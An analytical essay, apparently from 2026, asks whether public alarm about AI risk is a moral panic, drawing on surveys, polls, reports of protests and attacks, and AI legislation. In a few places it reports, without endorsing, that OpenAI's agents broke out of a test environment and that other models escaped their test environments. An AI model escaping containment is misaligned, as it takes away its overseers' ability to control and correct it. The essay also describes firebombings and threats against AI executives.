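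Open letters attract people who already agree with them, but a survey can also reach researchers who would never sign one. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI*, Karanam describes a survey in which a University College London team asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

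Karanam concludes that the survey corrects media hype about extinction. The survey shows that most researchers do not think of extinction first, and that the signers of the 2023 statement were not typical in this respect. But it does not show that researchers who did not name extinction dismiss the risk, just as the 93 per cent who did not name jobs do not necessarily think jobs are safe.

The survey counted worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, separately from existential risk. These worries made up another 4.0 per cent. Adding advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and loss of human agency (1.0) brings the total to 12 per cent at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. Some of those respondents may have had extinction in mind, but the categories don't show how many.

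As in the polls of the public, an open question that names no danger can produce a much lower figure than a closed question that names one. Suppose 3 researchers in 100 name extinction unprompted, and another 40 say they are "somewhat concerned" when asked about it directly. The open question gives 3 per cent and the closed one 43 per cent, and both figures are correct. A third kind of question asks for a probability of extinction, and many researchers answer with a figure well above zero.

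Experts also disagree along lines set by the history of their field. Galanos contrasts researchers who train neural networks with those in the older tradition of symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. Symbolic AI researchers remember the funding collapses that followed earlier excitement, and have often criticised talk of existential risk. This split fits Ungar's picture of a scientific dispute that no party can settle, and is unlike the broad agreement expected in a panic.

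### Do the warnings pay?

People often distrust warnings about AI because those making the warnings also sell it. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which could impress investors. Strict rules may also hurt small competitors more than large companies, which can afford the lawyers. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. According to Constantin, the organisers add that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

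If profit explained the alarm, warnings should come mainly from people who profit, and should stop when they hurt the people making them. The first expectation fits the evidence poorly, since many signers are academics with no AI product to sell. Some people have also raised the alarm against their own interests. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* covered a 2024 open letter by former employees who said AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns.

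The July 2026 letter is harder to interpret. Almost a quarter of the signers on the first day, 267 of 1,134, withheld their names, perhaps because they feared trouble at work. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees who signed by name were not defying anyone. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives signed as well. A slowdown that applied to every company would also hurt each of them less than slowing down alone, and could protect those in the lead. Actions that set a company back are better evidence of sincere concern. According to Axios, Altman said the hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, which is a large sacrifice for a company that only wants publicity.

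The elite-engineered model also requires that the fear distract the public from something else. Companies might want people to think about extinction instead of present harms such as bias, for which they could be liable, but experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no evidence that it distracts them. Elites in this model also usually direct fear at somebody else, whereas these executives were warning about their own products.

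The same rules should apply to people who dispute the alarm. LeCun is a leading expert, but in 2023 he worked for a company that regulation would have restricted. Willison discusses the July 2026 letter alongside another from the same period that defended open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that build on such models benefit when people believe the second letter. Anthropic did not sign it, and in its reply it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which would also protect its own business. Researchers who study bias and those who study extinction have interests too, because they compete with each other for grants and attention.

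If someone has a stake in a claim about AI risk, that is a reason to check the claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If it did, most warnings and most reassurances would be false, because most of them come from people with a stake.

### What remains between the waves

Organisations with paid staff can keep raising an issue after journalists lose interest, so their survival is a sign of lasting concern. In 2015, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* described the Future of Life Institute as volunteer-run. The institute now reports more than 35 full-time staff on the web page that carries its original announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI were founded after ChatGPT came out.

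The lists of signers also show that some people have stayed with the subject through at least two surges of attention and the quieter years before them. At least seven of the earliest signers of the 2015 letter signed the November 2026 statement: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Nate Soares, Thomas Dietterich, George Church, Huw Price and Roman Yampolskiy. Soares was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2015 and is now its president. Victoria Krakovna, a doctoral student in 2015, signed the July 2026 letter as a research scientist at Google. But the lists show only those who stayed, and people whose jobs involve worrying about AI have a reason to keep doing so. Funding would be a stricter test of whether the concern will last. If a handful of donors like Tallinn pay for most of the work, it could shrink quickly when they lose interest, however many people sign.

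Staff and donors do not amount to a mass movement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction produced no sustained public mobilisation. They note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the statements of 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They attribute the weak public response to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of anything in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover.

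They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded many people. With only three messages per theme, a single message can also have a large effect on a theme's result, and one unpopular line about AI as a therapist lowered the result for mental health. Choosing a message in a survey also doesn't show that someone would sign a petition or call a politician.

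Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious wish to find that warnings about it fail. But their finding supports the kind of campaign they recommend, which would appeal to the public's concerns about jobs and children. Four months after their paper appeared, the Seismic Foundation endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside trade unions and parents' groups.

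## Who gets the blame

People who raise an alarm usually also blame someone for it. In a moral panic they blame a group, known as a folk devil, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda's hostility criterion concerns how far the public has turned against that group.

Folk devils tend to be weak. Garland lists marginal, outsider groups among the conditions that favour a panic, and teenagers on scooters had no lobbyists. He also argues that people choose folk devils onto whom they can project their own guilt. Fury at child abusers, for example, may draw on parents' guilt about neglecting their children. Garland concedes that researchers often fail to show that such hidden anxieties exist, let alone that they caused the outcry.

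Blame for technological hazards shifts more easily. Ungar wrote of its "roulette dynamics", and Cavanagh compares it to passing a hot potato. After a fraud with a cloned voice, the victim's family could blame the fraudster, the company that sells the voice software, the bank that made the payment or the regulator that did nothing. Beck used the term "organised irresponsibility" for when many institutions help to produce a hazard, but the rules for proving fault let each one deny responsibility. For example, if a court requires proof of which factory poisoned a river, all the factories on its banks may escape liability, although together they did the damage.

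A scare without a folk devil is less likely to be a moral panic, but it may still be exaggerated. Goode and Ben-Yehuda count the 1976 swine flu alarm as exaggerated, though it had no human culprit. A danger can also be serious even when there is a folk devil. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet, but found so much of the material that he ended up trying to raise public concern.

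### Coding a passage

Researchers can measure blame by coding whom news reports and speeches name as the cause, by polling people about their trust in the accused, or by collecting records of harassment, protests and attacks. Coding is the most direct method. Take this invented passage from a newspaper column:

> Reckless tech bosses are gambling with our savings. Last week a gang used a cloned voice to take £9,000 from a widow. The firm that sells the software says its rules forbid fraud, and ministers are still "considering" the law they promised two years ago.

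| Actor | What the column blames them for | Hostile wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tech bosses | Taking risks with other people's money | "Reckless", "gambling" |
| The gang | Committing the fraud | None |
| The software firm | Nothing directly; it points to its users | None |
| Ministers | Failing to pass a law | Mild sarcasm |

The column blames three actors outright, which looks like Ungar's pattern. But it uses its harshest words for only one of them, and not for the people who took the money. A coder should therefore record blame and hostility separately. Coders would also have to agree whether to count the software firm among the "tech bosses", because doing so would make the blame look more concentrated.

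One column is weak evidence, but a researcher could code several hundred. If tech bosses received most of the blame and nearly all the hostile words, they would be strong candidates for the role of folk devil. Nobody seems to have published such a count covering several years of writing about AI, so most of the available evidence comes from polls and from reports of protests and attacks.

### Distrust of AI companies

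Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45 per cent had no trust at all in them, another 29 per cent answered "not so much", and 3 per cent had a lot. Gallup asked more broadly whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and 27 per cent said they did at least somewhat. That was down from 31 per cent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024, so the distrust is not new. Among adults under 30, however, the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent in a year.

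Young Americans also distrust individual executives. The broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people about nine technology leaders, and most respondents distrusted each one, according to Euronews (2026). Distrust ranged from 65 per cent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 per cent for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. The respondents were aged 18 to 34, as TechSpot notes, and 35 per cent trusted Nadella. Since the two figures for Nadella add up to 100, people who had never heard of him apparently had to choose a side too, so some of the distrust may be a reaction to the words "tech leader".

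The public distrusts many industries, so such figures need to be compared with those for other industries. By that comparison, AI's reputation is unusually bad. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 categories that the polling company Morning Consult tracks. Sixty per cent of AI brands fall in the most distrusted quarter of all brands, compared with 25 per cent for an average industry. In Britain, three in five people are not fans of the big AI companies, according to a YouGov poll covered in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026).

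Distrust is also milder than hostility. People can distrust their bank for years without wanting anyone punished. Anger is closer to hostility. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. They could be angry at the companies, the government or the chatbot that replaced a helpline.

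The narrow majority who told Quinnipiac that they feared human misuse more than AI agents did not name a culprit either. "Humans" could mean fraudsters, ordinary users, the Chinese government or the AI companies themselves. A company might welcome this answer because it shifts blame from the maker of a system to its users. Those who feared AI agents more chose an unusual folk devil, because agents are not a social group.

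People also disagree about who should be in charge of safety. In a survey published by Just Capital (2026), an organisation that rates companies on their conduct, the most popular choice to monitor AI was a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, with 23 per cent. An industry coalition got 18 per cent and an international board of experts 13 per cent, and 20 per cent were unsure. In a panic, people usually know whom they want stopped, so these scattered answers fit a technological hazard better than a panic, although the question was about future duties rather than past faults.

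### Protests, threats and attacks

The broadest opposition concerns data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. More than 60 per cent of Americans oppose building AI facilities in their own area, according to an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll cited by Common Dreams (2026). Police arrested at least 37 people at protests against data centres between January and early August 2026, most of whom had acted peacefully (Morales, 2026, *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials. In the Netherlands, police made hundreds of arrests after a protest over a Microsoft data centre turned violent (Tom's Hardware, *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*).

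Much of this opposition is about electricity bills and noise, and has little to do with fear of AI. Residents might object just as strongly to a factory. Arrest figures are a poor measure of how hostile the protesters were, because they also depend on how strictly the police enforce minor rules.

Some attacks are clearly connected to AI. On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that, according to federal officials, he carried a document that mentioned humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to list other AI executives. He has pleaded not guilty. Days earlier, someone had fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported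 a data centre, and Gibson found a note reading "No data centers" under the doormat. The police gave no motive. A research group based at Princeton University counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

In mid-April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported "no clear trend" in how common such incidents were. Three months later, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described a surge of threats. In one case, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". In September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in Montreal and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers" (Wilkins, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, 2026).

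These reports suggest that hostility grew during 2026, but they come mostly from journalists, who probably took more interest in threats after the attack on Altman's house. Police records covering several years would be better evidence. Researchers would also need to know how many threats executives in other unpopular industries receive.

The attackers' motives can be hard to classify too. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes extremists whose main aim is to destroy technology from those who add it to an existing list of enemies, as some eco-fascists and anarchists do. The second group might have attacked something else if AI didn't exist. GNET also cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Fear may make violence more acceptable, or people who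 already accept violence may be more afraid of technology.

### Can an AI executive be a folk devil?

AI executives meet some of the conditions. They are few, famous and widely distrusted, and part of the public seems to enjoy seeing them frightened. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) quotes online comments on the attack on Altman's house, including "He's not scared enough" and "Finally some good news on my feed". These comments don't show how many people feel this way, but the mods and rockers faced similar contempt.

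The obvious difference is that AI executives can respond to their critics. Crawford (2026), in *Data Centers Strike Back*, traced a television advertisement promising jobs and lower bills to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose leaders come from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Its campaign had booked 267 slots on one Washington station in three weeks, for $243,425. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports that Anthropic is also watching its opponents, though some of this may be ordinary security work after the threats in April.

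The authorities have also behaved differently. Police arrested the folk devils at Clacton, but they have mostly arrested critics at the data centres, and the White House has sided with the AI industry. Hostility towards AI executives is real and sometimes dangerous, but it does not put them in the social position of the mods and rockers.

Executives may also deserve blame. Garland's scapegoats take blame that belongs elsewhere, but the head of an AI company does decide what to build and when to release it. Whether the public blames executives too much depends on how much of the danger results from their decisions, and counting hostile words doesn't measure that.

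### Culture wars and "doomers"

Garland doubts that classic moral panics are still common. In the early 1960s, a fairly united establishment and a few news outlets could make it seem that all of society condemned the same group. Since then, the spread of media has given a platform to experts who dispute the alarm and activists who defend the accused. He describes a panic as a vertical relation between society and a deviant group, and a culture war as a more horizontal conflict between groups that each want their own way of life to prevail. In a culture war, the accused reject the role of folk devil, defend their conduct and express outrage in return. Garland's examples include disputes over gay marriage and over Muslim women wearing the hijab in schools.

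In the debate about AI, some of the returned outrage falls on "doomers", a name for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Two days after the attack on Altman's house, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the doomers should look at what they had "helped incite". Fortune (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in the web address of its report. In a statement carried by OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the campaign group PauseAI said that he had no role in the organisation. It said he had posted about 34 messages in its online forum over two years, none of them an explicit call to violence. Using one young man's alleged crime to describe everyone who shares his fear is close to what newspapers did with the Clacton arrests.

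The hostility increased in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that President Trump had made the dispute over AI safety starkly personal. Trump's ally David Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Curi and Caputo (2026) described in *Scoop* an effort by Trump's allies to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of "doomerism". In November, Wilcox (2026) called the company's founders "cultish" in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*.

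Some of this hostility may have had organised support. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted online attacks on people who warn about AI, including claims that these people were part of a paid campaign. Johnston sympathises with the people under attack, but acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI.

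Some people who complain of a panic are not defending the industry. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) argues that talk of doomsday distracts people from the failure of American regulators. Some people also call themselves "doomers", so a coder would have to read the whole sentence before counting the word as hostile.

Doomers fit the role of folk devil no better than executives do. Most Americans share at least some of the doomers' concern about human survival, so there is no consensus against them. The two sides are hostile to each other and each can defend itself, which fits Garland's description of a culture war much better than it fits a moral panic.

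Even so, opinion does not divide cleanly between the two camps. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, as one would expect in a culture war. But Gallup found that only 35 per cent of Republicans, the most trusting political group, had at least some trust in businesses using AI. Amodei has opponents in both camps. Trump's allies attack him for warning about AI, and about three quarters of the young Americans in the CNBC poll do not trust him to develop it responsibly.

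## What governments do, and whether it lasts

A law usually stays in force until someone repeals it, even if public anger fades. Government action therefore leaves a clearer record than a change in public mood, and researchers can measure it in four ways.

The simplest indicator is the number of measures that pass. Researchers can also look at timing, because a law that passes within weeks of a scandal is more likely to be a response to headlines than one that takes three years. They can look at who a measure applies to. Laws aimed at folk devils tend to punish individuals, while laws about technological hazards more often place duties on organisations, such as testing a product or reporting accidents. Finally, they can check whether a measure has the staff, budget and enforcement it needs to survive in practice.

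How far a measure has progressed also matters. A speech, a bill, a signed law, a law in force and a fine are very different, though a headline could describe any of them as a crackdown on AI.

### Panics leave laws behind too

A law's survival doesn't prove lasting concern, because panics can leave permanent laws behind, as the Mann Act shows. Garland calls this the productivity of moral panics. In his account, the American panic over drugs drove the build-up of mass imprisonment, and repeated outcries over sex offenders led to an intrusive system of supervision and confinement. He also cites James Morone, who argued that outcries over alcohol, the sex trade and drugs gave the United States enforcement powers that suspicion of big government would otherwise have prevented.

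A law's survival can't prove that the concern behind it was sound, because laws and agencies can last for other reasons. An agency has employees who want to keep their jobs, and a politician who proposes to abolish it risks being blamed for the next crime.

Garland also warns against the opposite mistake of crediting panics with too much. The first outcry over child abuse may have done little more than put the problem on the political agenda. What people then learned about the abuse could by itself explain the laws that followed.

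If legislators cite new evidence of harm when a law comes up for revision, the law probably no longer depends on the original scare. Repeal doesn't necessarily mean the concern was a passing panic, because a new government can drop a sensible policy for reasons unrelated to the risk.

### Counting bills and laws

American states pass most of the country's AI laws, and two organisations publish widely used counts of them. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives its count in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. The figures here from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, come from its *Policy and Governance* and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

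| Year | Bills introduced (MultiState) | Laws enacted (MultiState) | Laws enacted (Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not given | Not given | 1 |
| 2023 | Not given | Not given | 49 |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 131 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 150 |

The number of bills introduced almost doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the share enacted fell from about 16 per cent to 12 per cent, so counting only bills would exaggerate how much governments had done. MultiState's count of laws rose by 45 per cent in 2025, but Stanford HAI's rose by 15 per cent. The Stanford figures come from different editions, which may not be fully comparable.

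Counts of bills vary even more. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, up from 86 in 2023. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 in 2025, because it left out bills on government use and strategy that set no direct obligations for industry. A researcher could report 1,208, 589 or 210 bills for the same year.

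Very few of these laws concern extinction or loss of control. The closest are frontier laws, which cover the developers of the most powerful models. California and New York enacted the only two in 2025, little more than 1 per cent of that year's state AI laws. Most of the legislation responds to present harms such as deepfakes, and some protects the technology. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for example, limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computing resources, including AI tools.

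Counts of regulations also hide changes of direction, because an order that removes rules can add to the count as much as one that imposes them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 25 federal AI regulations in 2023 and 59 in 2024, and the next edition counted 58 in 2025. The total hardly changed from 2024 to 2025, although a new president had reversed the government's AI policy that January.

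Congressional hearings show whether legislators are still paying attention. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The two ratios used for news coverage, applied loosely to these yearly figures, give a persistence of 0.78 and a floor ratio of 5.7, so the number of witnesses in 2025 was still far above its 2022 level. But legislators can pay attention to AI without being alarmed by it. Companies supplied 13 per cent of the witnesses in 2017–18 and 37 per cent in the Congress that began in 2025, while the share from universities fell from 26 to 15 per cent.

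### From the peak to the statute book

The next table shows where six measures stood in early December 2026. It counts months from the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, when attention to that risk peaked.

| Measure | Decisive step | Months after May 2023 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | Issued October 2023 | 5 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | 14 | In force, with some rules postponed |
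| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 16 | Never became law |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 28 | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted December 2025 | 31 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | 37 | Takes effect January 2027 |

The measure adopted fastest was also the first to end. Later measures look less like reactions to the headlines of 2023, but this depends on which peak in news coverage they are compared with. Coverage of extinction risk surged again in 2025, and California's SB 53 came soon after that surge.

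The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The alarm of 2023 therefore did not prompt the act, though it may have influenced the final text.

All six measures place duties mainly on organisations, as expected for a technological hazard. Other AI laws look more like products of a moral panic because they punish individuals whom the public despises. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, though it also requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Britain announced plans in 2025 to criminalise AI tools that generate sexual images of children. The victims in both cases are real, so the form of a law indicates what type of alarm produced it, not whether the alarm was justified.

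### Washington changes its mind

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and work on privacy, civil rights and jobs. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on returning to office in January 2025, and issued his own order to remove barriers to AI development.

A new president cancelled his predecessor's order on AI, but Pew's measure of public concern hardly moved between 2024 and 2025. Executive orders are a poor test of whether concern lasts, because a new president can cancel them with a signature.

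The federal government then turned against state rules. The Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill in July 2025, but that December an executive order set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' willingness to avoid conflicting laws. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State AI laws could therefore disappear even if voters in those states remained just as worried.

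### Institutes that outlive their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, other governments including Japan, France, Canada and South Korea pledged to create their own.

Both original institutes still exist, but neither has "safety" in its name. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

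A new name matters less than what the staff do and whom they answer to. PBS News reports that officials at the American centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny unit that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Recording only whether the agency exists would suggest that it had outlasted the 2023 alarm, even though a safety agency that no longer publishes is of little use to the public.

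Congress could make the centre more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A committee vote is an early step, and even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

### Three states and one model law

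California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed both chambers in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped a milder bill, SB 53. The bill requires developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. It sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from an incident. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports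 that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. The strength of a law also depends on how hard its opponents lobby, so it is an unreliable measure of concern.

Other states have copied SB 53, which suggests that it was more than one governor's gesture. New York's RAISE Act differed from it at first, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two (IAPP, *The new frontier*). Illinois went further with the first requirement for independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, so the incident can't have prompted it.

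Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about whether publishing safety plans achieves much. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Moses objects that the companies' own reports underestimate threats and leave out important information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the point of the law is to produce evidence. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so it makes sense to collect information first.

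That argument bears on Garland's problem because legislators acting in a panic usually assume the danger is real, whereas SB 53 should make the danger easier to check. If several years of incident reports showed little harm, they would weaken the case for stricter rules. But this works only if the companies report honestly and the state has staff who can understand the reports.

### Europe enforces one part and postpones another

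The EU AI Act applies in stages. Rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible has 36 people, which is small for overseeing some of the world's largest companies.

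The AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These requests are stronger evidence of survival than the text of the act, though a request is a much milder step than a fine.

National governments have moved more slowly. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 members had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was in August 2025.

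The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the official reason is that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they could comply. The same amendment tightened the law elsewhere by adding a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

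The postponed rules deal mostly with present harms, while the rules on the most powerful models took effect on time. Similarly, in the United States, Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and then postponed its main deadlines to mid-2026, while California's frontier law took effect three months after the governor signed it. Harms that researchers have documented for years seem harder to regulate than disasters that have not happened. A likely reason is that rules on hiring and lending affect thousands of businesses, while a frontier law affects only a handful. Delay may therefore reflect how many organisations a law would burden rather than how much people care about the harm.

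### From "Safety" to "Action"

The 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park was called the AI Safety Summit, and the February 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit. In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries endorsed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a general shift at international meetings from safety to investment, wider use of AI and national control of it.

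The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the shift to a backlash against panic. The German foundation argues that a well-funded network had stoked fear of superintelligence, and that people turned against the warnings when no such system appeared. But the foundation itself says that the forecasts gave 2030 as the earliest date for disaster, so the absence of a disaster in 2025 did not test them. Competition with China, which the foundation also discusses, explains the shift at least as well.

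Summits are a weak indicator because their declarations aren't binding and the host has a large say in the theme. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly approved an independent scientific panel on AI, a step that may last longer.

### New proposals in 2026

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 led to a new round of proposals. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations, which appeared on 18 November. The press release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists them:

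- The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and use their models.
- Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

California doesn't yet have the "emergency shutdown authority" that the release presents as new. Legislators would first have to pass a bill, and most California bills take effect only the following January.

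The proposals revive part of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. This time the release cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. That is consistent with concern following the evidence, but Newsom also uses the release to attack Trump and may have political reasons for wanting stricter rules.

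There are many federal proposals on AI but little federal law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In August, a congressman was pressing for a committee to take up one of the most prominent, the FRONTIER Act, and to add rules on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August, but it is voluntary, and the public had still not seen it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

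Talks between the United States and China have also produced announcements but no binding rules. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks recorded this.

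China's economic planning agency said the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These are plans, but Chinese regulators had already issued binding rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. Stanford HAI counts only one Chinese AI law from 2016 to 2025, compared with 25 for the United States, because its count covers acts of the legislature and leaves out most of what Chinese regulators do.

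## Whether the reaction exceeds the danger

Coverage, polls and laws show how strongly people have reacted to AI. Calling that reaction a panic implies that it exceeds the danger, and Garland treats this claim as the starting point of any moral panic analysis. The other four criteria can't establish a panic by themselves, because a deadly epidemic would also cause sudden fear, wide agreement and anger at whoever seemed responsible.

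### Tests of disproportion

*Morální panika a její kritici*, a Czech review of the debate (Slačálek, 2018), lists Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five tests of disproportion. A reaction may be disproportionate if people inflate figures, warn of a threat that doesn't exist or spread rumours. It may also be disproportionate if a similar harm gets much less attention, or if concern about the same issue grows over time while the harm does not.

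Goode and Ben-Yehuda take several examples from the sociologist Barry Glassner. "Road rage" worried Americans more than drunk driving did, although road rage killed a couple of dozen motorists a year and drunk driving killed roughly 16,000 people. Fear of crime has also risen while the crime rate fell.

These tests can mislead when an alarm prompts people to act. Goode and Ben-Yehuda include the "Y2K problem" among exaggerated fears, because computers caused only minor trouble when the year 2000 arrived. But programmers had spent years repairing the fault, so the alarm may have helped prevent worse trouble.

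### Objections to measuring proportion

Showing that a reaction is disproportionate requires knowing how large the harm is and what reaction would suit a harm of that size. Critics have disputed both steps.

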